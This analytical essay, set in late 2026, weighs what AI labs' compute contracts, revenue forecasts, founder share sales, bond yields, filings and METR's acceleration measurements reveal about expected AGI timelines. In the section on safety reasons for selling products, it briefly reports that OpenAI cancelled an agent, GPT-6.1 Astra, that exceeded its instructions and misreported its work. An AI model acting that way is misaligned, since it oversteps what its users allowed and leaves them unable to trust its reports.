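Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on compute, and half of it falls due after 2030. These contracts mostly show that Anthropic expects demand for compute to last, though commitments with dates could in principle show when a lab expects AGI. Revenue forecasts and the founders' share sales reveal even less about timing. Bond prices suggest that investors are not counting on AI to transform the economy within ten years, but they may know less about the technology than the labs do.

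### Anthropic's compute contracts

Anthropic's amended S-1 listed commitments of about $895 billion. A later version of the prospectus put the total at $900.9 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. The table divides that total by date.

| When payments fall due | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
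| After 2030 | $449.3bn | Depends on the length of each contract |

If Anthropic kept spending 58 percent of its revenue on compute, as it did in the third quarter, it would need annual revenue of about $200 billion to make payments of $117 billion a year. That is two and a half times its estimated run rate at the end of October. Anthropic is therefore relying on more growth, but far less than it has had in the past year.

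Anthropic's largest contracts are a $161.2 billion equipment lease with Broadcom and agreements to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and at least $110 billion with Amazon. It may also spend up to $120.5 billion on chips from SpaceX.AI. Hindustan Times reports that the Amazon agreement lasts until April 2036 and the SpaceX.AI agreement runs into 2029. Anthropic also has a 20-year lease on a data campus in Kentucky.

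A company that was hedging would have a mixture of long and short commitments like this one. It would also have ways to exit them, and Anthropic has fewer of those. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the first public S-1 and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of them by value. Some of the agreements include termination rights, or payments that depend on the supplier delivering the capacity.

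A ten-year contract doesn't show whether Anthropic expects progress to be slow or fast. If progress is slow, Anthropic will still need chips in 2035 to run coding agents for its customers, and if AGI arrives in 2029 and people want a great deal of work from it, the company will need even more. The contract would be a mistake if demand collapsed, if a rival took Anthropic's customers, or if AI came to need so little compute that the promised spending was wasted. Suppliers also want long contracts because a data centre takes years to pay for itself.

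The timing of the payments is slightly more informative. The Amazon agreement averages $11 billion a year, while SpaceX.AI will receive about $37 billion a year once it has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. A lab would want more compute early if it thought the next three years would be decisive, but also if it was turning customers away, as Anthropic was in 2026.

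### Amodei's bankruptcy argument

Early in 2026, Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more compute. Amodei had a hunch, which he put at about 50 percent, that "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. By this he means AI that matches Nobel Prize winners, a higher standard than AGI. He was at least 95 percent confident that it would arrive within ten years. Patel thought anyone who believed this should want the biggest data centre possible, because work of that quality would be worth trillions of dollars.

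Amodei said he was surer of the technology than of the revenue, because new drugs have to be tested and manufactured and companies take time to adopt new tools. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive one or two years after the technology, or possibly five. But a lab has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them.

He illustrated the danger with Anthropic's own growth. Its annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of the year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A lab that bought $1 trillion of compute a year on this assumption would go bankrupt if revenue were only $800 billion, or if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

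An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a confident lab. Suppose a lab has $100 billion in cash and must sign now for the compute it will use next year. Each dollar of compute can support up to $1.50 of revenue. If powerful AI sells as soon as the lab hopes, customers will want to spend $450 billion next year. If sales come a year late, customers will spend only $100 billion next year.

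| Compute bought | Revenue arrives on time | Revenue arrives a year late |
|---|---|---|
| $300bn | $150bn profit | $200bn loss, and bankruptcy |
| $100bn | $50bn profit | Breaks even |

Suppose also that the lab's business after next year is worth $500 billion if it survives. The larger purchase earns an extra $100 billion if revenue is on time. If revenue is late, it costs the lab its $100 billion in cash and its $500 billion future. With a probability p that revenue arrives on time, the larger purchase is worthwhile only if

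p × 100 > (1 − p) × 600,

which requires p to be above about 86 percent. A lab that was 80 percent sure of the revenue should still buy the smaller amount.

Patel replied that a real country of geniuses would not have to wait for customers, because if drug companies and banks were slow to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research for the lab. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring much more than $300 billion would, and Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Suppose the extra compute in the example would be worth $1,000 billion to the lab, instead of $100 billion, if powerful AI came on time. The larger purchase is then worthwhile whenever p is above 37.5 percent.

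The disagreement therefore depends on how quickly the benefit of extra compute shrinks. Amodei believes each doubling of research spending brings a similar improvement, so a lab already spending $50 billion a year on research gains little from another $20 billion. Patel replied that even the diminished return on a genius could be quite high. He is right that Amodei's caution becomes harder to explain the more literally one takes "country of geniuses". Amodei is right that a year's delay can ruin a lab, although investors might rescue one whose models were still improving fast.

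Patel also asked why Anthropic had told investors it would become profitable in 2028, just when such an AI might make further investment most valuable. Amodei said that profit in this industry is mostly a result of misjudging demand. In his simplified model, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers want more than the lab expected, profit rises and less compute is left for research, and the reverse happens if they want less. In line with the funding reading, he added that no lab could put all its compute into training, because without revenue it couldn't raise money or buy compute for the following year.

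Amodei answered the complaint that nobody was buying enough compute by saying that the industry as a whole was. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres that year and tripling the figure annually, which would mean about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. But the 2029 figures assume that the trend continues for three years, and companies have not signed contracts on that scale.

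Events later in 2026 support part of his argument. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, and four quarters at that pace would multiply it by 4.7, close to the fivefold growth that he said would ruin a lab that had planned for tenfold. Anthropic had instead bought too little compute, a mistake it could easily survive, although it spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term capacity and lost some sales.

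*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, concludes that Anthropic's actions do not seem to fully reflect the optimism of its leader, Amodei, but that a company growing this fast can die if it overextends. Patel told Amodei that Anthropic's purchases were also consistent with believing that trillions of dollars of value were ten years away. Amodei rejected that view and said he found it hard to imagine AI not bringing in trillions in revenue before 2030. Amodei could be sincere even if Patel is right about the purchases, because a lab that is cautious about revenue would sign much the same contracts as one that doubts AGI is close.

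### OpenAI's forecasts to 2030

OpenAI's long-range forecasts look modest beside its leaders' statements about AGI. It forecast $280 billion in revenue for 2030, eight times what it expects for 2026. That requires growth of about 68 percent a year, whereas revenue is on course to grow by about 170 percent in 2026. The 2030 forecast equals about half a percent of human wages, which Patel put at around $50 trillion a year in the interview with Amodei.

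In an online forum argument about earlier projections, a sceptic wrote that headlines about AGI by 2027 suggested something much scarier than the $34.5 billion in revenue that Anthropic expected that year. The sceptic also wrote that OpenAI reportedly expected $100 billion to $120 billion in revenue in 2029 and no profit before then. Microsoft alone takes in about $250 billion a year.

A defender of short timelines replied that revenue could lag well behind what AI can do. AI might first earn money in a few areas such as programming, then become good enough to speed up AI research. Labs would use most of their compute for that research and might reach AGI before selling anything based on it. Revenue would explode only after that, and OpenAI would not present this scenario to investors. The defender conceded that OpenAI's figure of $100 billion for 2029 was harder to reconcile with AGI arriving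 soon, but suggested that OpenAI thought investors wouldn't believe a higher one.

The sceptic then asked whether the defender thought OpenAI was telling the truth when it said AGI was near but lying when its forecasts implied it wasn't. The defender answered that neither deserved much trust and that people should look at the evidence on AI progress themselves. This is a fair answer, but it means the defender can't use the labs' announcements or forecasts as evidence of what the labs believe.

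Both statements could also be honest. Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AGI will bring it $2 trillion in 2030 and a 60 percent chance that it will earn $280 billion without AGI. Its expected revenue would be $968 billion, but its most likely revenue would be $280 billion. Companies usually prefer to give investors a figure they expect to reach, since falling short hurts them, as OpenAI found this autumn. On this interpretation, the forecast suggests that OpenAI thinks enormous revenue from AGI by 2030 is less likely than not, but it does not show that OpenAI thinks AGI is decades away.

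The forecasts have also been inaccurate. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as it had reportedly expected for the whole of 2027. In 2026 OpenAI misjudged its own use of cash by 80 percent within a year, so it cannot know much about 2030. Brockman's remark to staff that two years is an eternity in AI suggests that OpenAI's managers know this.

### What the founders sold and kept

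Anthropic's seven co-founders sold shares worth $1.96 billion in the November offering. Dario and Daniela Amodei each told the US securities regulator that they sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, for about $280 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. IBTimes UK gives the same number for Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. By the company's own totals, the offering raised $93.5 billion, including extra shares bought by the underwriters, and Anthropic received $91.6 billion. The $1.9 billion difference is about what the founders sold.

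Dario Amodei sold about 1.4 percent of his holding. After the sale he reported holding 202.8 million shares and share awards directly and 35.9 million through trusts, worth $19.8 billion in total at the offer price. By 3 December the shares had risen 45 percent above that price, so he had missed a gain of about $126 million on the shares he sold.

Diversification, which means spreading wealth so that one failure can't destroy it, easily explains a small sale like this. A founder who is 95 percent sure that Anthropic will succeed still faces a 5 percent chance of losing nearly everything. Selling 1.4 percent of the shares costs the founder very little if the company succeeds and leaves $280 million if it fails. A founder would have good reason to do this whether they expected AGI in 2028 or in 2050.

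The shares the founders kept are not strong evidence of confidence either, because they had agreed, according to The Tech Portal, not to sell more for up to 365 days. If most of them sold half their shares once the restriction ended, diversification would explain those sales less well, because far smaller sales would already have made them financially secure.

Expecting AGI soon may even be a reason to sell shares. If AI is about to make everyone rich, money is worth more now than it will be later. If AI is about to kill everyone, savings will be worthless. Either way, it makes sense to spend more today. A well-known argument applies the same reasoning to everyone who lends or borrows money.

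### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a 2023 forum post, which later became an academic paper, that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, interest rates would be much higher. Their argument concerns the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. Economists relate it to people's expectations with a formula called the Ramsey rule:

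r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate of the economy. ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they will not be alive, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a mix of lean and rich years. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they want to borrow more and save less now, so lenders can charge more. A higher risk of extinction also raises rates because it gives people less reason to save. Interest rates should therefore rise if people expect either helpful or catastrophic AI.

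If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors were decisively rejecting the idea that such AI would arrive within ten years, or they were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

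Real rates have risen a good deal since then. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, puts them at 2.78 percent for ten-year bonds and 3.19 percent for 30-year bonds on 23 November 2026. The ten-year rate had risen about one percentage point in a year, and an auction on 19 November produced the highest real yield on new ten-year bonds since 2002.

These rates are still far below what Amodei's forecasts imply. He told Patel that AI might make the economy grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. If investors were certain that growth would stay at 2 percent for five years and then run at 15 percent for the next five, average growth would be 8.5 percent. The Ramsey rule would then give a ten-year real rate of 9.5 percent.

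Investors who thought this was merely possible would push rates up much less. If they give it a 50 percent chance and otherwise expect 2 percent growth, the same model puts the rate at about 5.7 percent. At a 20 percent chance the rate is about 4 percent, only one percentage point above the rate with no chance of fast growth. Bond markets are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect an AI boom within ten years, but weak evidence that they think one is impossible.

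One objection to the argument itself is that AI might enrich only a small group, leaving everyone else with good reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that this would weaken the effect, but reply that wealthy people's choices have the most influence on bond prices, and that growth of 30 percent could not happen without benefits across the economy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brought cures for diseases instead of larger quantities of familiar goods, for instance, people might save more to afford those cures.

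A reader of the original post doubted that people who feared extinction would borrow and spend, because borrowers who can't affect the outcome should plan for the case in which they survive and have to repay the loan. Another reader pointed out that inflation-protected bonds return at least their original face value, so if AI made prices fall, the quoted yield would understate what lenders expected to earn. The second objection has little force now, because ordinary and inflation-protected ten-year bonds together implied inflation of a little over 2 percent a year in November 2026.

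Competition for wealth could raise interest rates even more than the basic argument predicts. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which each household's share of the income from AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In this model, expecting transformative AI raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent.

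### How bonds have reacted to AI news

Researchers have since tested whether news about AI raises interest rates, and so far it seems to lower them. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models, up to December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted an earlier date for general AI.

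In the simplest model, this means that the average release made investors expect slightly slower growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or a slightly lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. That would be a strange response to good news about AI, and economists have proposed other explanations. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer. It may also enrich wealthy households that save much of their income and want safe assets. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions whether falling yields are bad news about growth, and related research by one of its contributors, Howard Kung, suggests that AI could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

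These explanations weaken the original argument, because if good news about AI can lower yields, low yields don't show that investors expect little from it. Andrews and Farboodi find that model releases move the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI, and conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. They also report a complication from *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download.

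AI also does not seem to explain why interest rates have risen since 2020. Many estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", added up the changes in their estimates over three-day periods around important news. Around AI releases, these estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise and central bank news for none of it, leaving most of the rise unexplained.

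Their data ended in 2025, before most of the latest rise, and investors may learn about AI gradually instead of on release days. But a more recent episode supports the same conclusion. In early November 2026, shares in AI companies fell sharply as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. Brooks (2026) found in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that long-term bond yields barely moved, and attributed their earlier rise to government deficits. This is better evidence about whether building data centres raises yields than about AGI, since a rule that delays construction might not change anyone's view of what AI will eventually do.

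Company investment suggests more optimism than bonds do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Andrews and Farboodi say the results imply high expected economic growth, with great uncertainty.

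Bond prices reflect the expectations of pension funds, banks and governments, most of which have never seen an unreleased model. These investors have money at stake and little reason to promote AI, so bond prices are evidence about whether AGI is near, but they can't show whether lab leaders believe their own forecasts. Investment by the technology firms is more relevant to what lab leaders believe, because one of those firms, Google, also runs a frontier lab. But Google, like the others, has customers waiting for computing capacity, so it would have reason to build data centres even if it expected AGI to take decades.

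## What the labs say about AGI, and what measurements show

Two findings from November 2026 are better evidence about the timing of AGI than any product a lab has put on sale. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because its own AI was helping. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatically faster progress. A lab can double its pace and still be far from AGI, but these findings are about the technology itself, whereas a product such as a video app is at best a clue to what its makers think of the technology.

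### What a statement costs

A forecast is better evidence when the speaker stands to lose something if it is wrong. Let the claim that AGI is close be worth b to a company in publicity, recruits and investment, and let it cost the company c if it proves false. A company that gives the claim a probability p of being true gains by making it when

b > (1 − p) × c.

If b is 1 and c is 0.5, the company gains even when p is zero, so a listener learns nothing from the claim. If b is still 1 but c is 4, the company gains only when p is above 75 percent.

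Executives risk very little by what they say in interviews. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said that he was "one of the most bullish" people about how fast AI would improve, and that he had wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful systems came closer. He may have been sincere, but an executive who privately expected AGI in 2050 could have said the same. Publishing an essay is slightly riskier, because its author can't later excuse a claim as a careless answer.

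A company has less to gain from misleading its own staff, who can compare what managers write with what they see at work. But employees often own shares, and a company-wide memo can reach reporters within a day, as Brockman's did.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic while the company was preparing to sell shares, and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". Resigning at such a time can cost an employee a lot of money, so this is good evidence that the researcher was worried. But it is only one person's opinion, and it concerns the danger of AI rather than when AGI will arrive.

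An S-1's risk warnings are weaker evidence than its financial figures, because the legal danger lies mainly in leaving a warning out. Suppose that omitting a warning would cost a company $10 billion if the event happened, while including it would cost $10 million in lost investor enthusiasm. The company should then include the warning if it thinks the event has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Semafor's parody of an AI company's risk factors begins with "no guarantee" that the products will not bring about the collapse of civilisation. A lawyer might advise including such a warning even if they found the idea absurd.

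### The threshold in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more powerful. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic can meet in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe, or expect, as much progress in one year as it would otherwise have made in two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and further acceleration must look likely if the trend continues.

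Zinner compares three versions of the relevant paragraph in the S-1. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had missed one in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 10 November, Anthropic dropped that qualification and wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

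A company risks little by warning that it "may imminently meet" a threshold. The later wording is stronger evidence because it reports a decision, so it would be false if nobody at Anthropic had made one. The decision also has consequences, because at this threshold Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and take on ambitious security research. These plans are expensive, although the policy leaves Anthropic considerable discretion over how to carry them out.

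The determination is still partly a forecast. Anthropic has not told investors which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. On 9 November it published a safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold, and said the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The two documents are consistent, since one covers a single model and the other covers where the company is heading. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article relaying Gizmodo, similarly interprets the change as a new assessment of future risk, not a discovery.

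Legal caution may explain some of the change. METR, an outside group, reported a doubling on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. If the company had still described the threshold as approaching, a shareholder who lost money could have asked why.

### Calls for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the AI industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

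The essay put little of Anthropic's business at risk, because the slowdown it proposed would require other companies to join. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would do the rest only if the whole industry did. An agreed slowdown might help a leading lab, since rivals would have less chance to overtake it. Hindustan Times reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. That promise was stronger, but investors couldn't yet tell how much it would cost them.

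On 30 November, Amodei announced steps Anthropic was taking alone. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pre-training (the first stage of training) the company's next model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay had let the company move staff to security work, where they fixed more than 18,000 problems.

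Releasing the next model six weeks late might cost Anthropic roughly $1.8 billion in sales. This assumes that the model would have raised sales by 20 percent, an invented figure, from Sacra's estimated run rate of $80 billion. A company that regarded recursive self-improvement as science fiction would have little reason to pay that. But the cost may be lower, because Anthropic has more demand than it can serve and could rent the idle training chips to customers during the delay. It also announced the delay after it had received the investors' money from the share sale.

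The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended in the same essay. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. With gaps that short, a wait of 60 to 90 days could have prevented each model from helping much with the next one, while 14 days would only have shortened the time it could help. Amodei said the wait might grow over time. Anthropic has chosen a shorter one for now, perhaps because its rivals have not agreed to wait at all.

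OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express reports that the company claims to be "making strong progress" towards one that can advance both deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Setting a date is riskier for OpenAI than saying AGI will come "soon", because anyone can check the result in 15 months. However, a company can aim for something it thinks it will probably miss, and OpenAI will decide for itself whether its system counts as an AI researcher. Even complete success would automate only one profession, and Patel doubts that an automated researcher could work out how to automate the others.

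### AGI talk as a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in the report that uses Merchant's history as a source that the promise of AGI is central to how AI firms sell themselves to investors. In its account, that promise sustains spending on chips and data centres and makes the faults of present models look temporary. It can also excuse almost any expense or harm, since a future AGI is supposed to solve problems such as climate change. The institute compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US government programme of the 1980s that spent $1 billion seeking broad advances in AI and failed to meet even its own goals.

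The institute also cites a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That is a serious objection to confident forecasts made at the time. But the survey predates the acceleration METR measured, so it doesn't show what those researchers would think of the newer evidence.

If talking about AGI attracts capital, a lab's statements that AGI is near are poor evidence that it is. They aren't evidence against it either, because a lab with excellent reasons to expect AGI soon would also tell investors so.

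The institute also criticizes warnings about human extinction, which it thinks help the industry by making AI look all-powerful. Others call this "doom marketing". Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions that accusation when describing a blog post in which Anthropic suggested a slowdown, days after filing confidentially to go public in June. Fortune (2026) reports that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in the post that Claude produced more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's software, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code. The post could have served as an advertisement, since those figures would appeal to a company deciding whether to buy a coding agent.

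One reply is that asking to delay your own product is an odd way to sell it. The State of AI argues that no bank selling Anthropic's shares would want headlines in which the company's own head of alignment says there is no plan, and that companies usually pay to keep such messages quiet. It suggests that when a lab recruits people who take extinction seriously, some will say so in public. It adds that a personal estimate of the odds is not a measurement, and that one of these people, Hubinger, described the risk from current models as low.

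The S-1 is a useful test of these claims because its purpose is to sell shares. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and tried to sound like a normal company. But he also found that it put recursive self-improvement at the centre of its business plan. So Anthropic emphasised fast progress and played down the danger when it had the most to gain from pleasing investors. This supports the AI Now Institute's view of AGI talk but not its view of extinction warnings, since Anthropic would have included more warnings if it thought they helped sell shares.

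### Safety reasons for selling products

OpenAI and Anthropic also give safety reasons for releasing products. OpenAI argues that releasing AI gradually gives people and institutions time to adapt before the most powerful systems arrive. Anthropic argues that some safety research requires frontier models, and that a lab needs commercial success to keep building them. According to Big Technology, Amodei hopes that a larger Anthropic will have more influence over the rest of the industry.

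Anthropic's argument is the funding reading with safety added as the purpose of the money. On either account, the lab would sell products, raise large sums and put much of its compute into research. But a lab that sells products for the sake of safety, rather than only to build the next model, would be expected to sometimes give up revenue for safety when no customer or regulator has asked it to. The six-week delay is the best example so far, if Amodei has described the reasons for it correctly. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is less informative, because customers would not have wanted an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work.

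If OpenAI releases models to introduce AI gradually, as it says, its releases should be small and frequent, people who can't pay should have broad access, and the models inside the lab should differ little from those on sale. If the purpose is funding, releases should come only when they bring in customers or investors. OpenAI served hundreds of millions of free users before it sold any advertising. This fits gradual release, but OpenAI was also building an audience that it could later charge or show ads to.

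The two safety arguments can conflict. Anthropic's pause on general releases gives it more time to check new models, but if it keeps improving them internally, the next public release will be a bigger jump for society to absorb.

Neither argument is much evidence about timing. A lab that expected AGI in 2045 could still think that frontier models help safety research and that people adapt better to gradual change. Gradual release matters more when progress is fast, so a lab that expected AGI soon would have stronger reasons to adopt it, but a lab that expected AGI late could give the same reason just as easily.

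### Measurements of AI progress

METR's best-known measurement is the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, this was about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR put it at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this measure can't show whether newer models can do a week's work. A 50% success rate is also too low for dependable work, even on tasks with clear instructions.

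In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

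Such extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through the two figures reaches 100 percent in early 2028. If instead the odds keep growing by the same factor every six months, as they did from about 1 to 99 in February to 26 to 74 in August, the share passes 90 percent by February 2027. Progress could also stall if the easiest quarter of the work was automated first.

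METR's November investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives the most relevant evidence. Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025, a speed of 1.9 means it has risen by 19 points a year since then. The table compares this estimate with others, using figures from METR, Zinner, Mowshowitz and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

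| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| Rise in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other labs' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

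Anthropic concluded in August that its progress had not yet doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but says Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so the trend matters more than the exact date of the crossing.

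Looking only at the models Anthropic sells can hide the change in pace. Mowshowitz notes that progress across the public models could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### What is causing the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, estimating that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that extra hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

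Staff report far larger gains. Those using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures came from informal Slack polls and interviews, the Indian Express notes. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a similar survey, partly because earlier research found that people are poor at estimating their own speed-up.

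A twelvefold gain for staff could produce only a twofold gain for the company. Suppose staff work took 55 percent of research time and AI now makes it 12 times faster, while the other 45 percent was waiting for experiments, which AI doesn't shorten. Research would then take 0.45 + 0.55 / 12, or about half as long as before. Even if staff were infinitely fast, it would be only about 2.2 times faster than it was originally. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it learned more. Staff overestimating their own gain would explain the difference between the two figures at least as well as time spent waiting for experiments.

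The report has other weaknesses. It covers tasks with clear answers, which ordinary work often lacks. An index also has no natural unit, so 19 points now don't necessarily represent nearly twice the practical ability that 10 points did earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially valuable and could show other labs how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

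Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. They have some reason to, since METR has twice published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the finished report and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

In an independent test from July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has released better models since. But the result fits METR's finding that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make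 the most important contributions to training on its own.

### Why products add little to this evidence

Nobody has measured how much progress remains before AGI. If AGI was 10 years away at the old pace, doubling that pace and keeping it there would bring it within five years, but if it was 30 years away, it would still take 15. If the pace instead kept rising, to twice the old one in the first year and then four, eight and 16 times in the next three, 30 years of progress would take four. But the evidence that the pace will keep rising is much weaker than the evidence that it has risen.

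Even so, such measurements can change an estimate more than a product can. The observer described earlier gives AGI a 20 percent chance of being near. If METR's finding is three times as likely when AGI is near as when it is not (an invented figure), the observer's estimate rises to about 43 percent. In the earlier example, a lab was about 0.86 times as likely to launch an odd product if AGI was near as if it was not. Learning of such a product after METR's finding would lower the estimate only to about 39 percent.

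The product adds even less evidence than that, because the lab's leaders base their beliefs partly on the same test scores, training results and staff reports that METR examined. An observer who knew everything the leaders knew could learn about their motives and judgement from their choice of products, but nothing more about the technology.

Outsiders can learn something from Anthropic's conduct, because its leaders know things that outsiders don't and it redacts some of what it publishes. But decisions about research are a better guide to the hidden evidence than decisions about what to sell. What Anthropic's researchers are seeing will matter more than what its customers want when it decides whether to extend the January delay and whether to lengthen the 14-day wait towards the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends.
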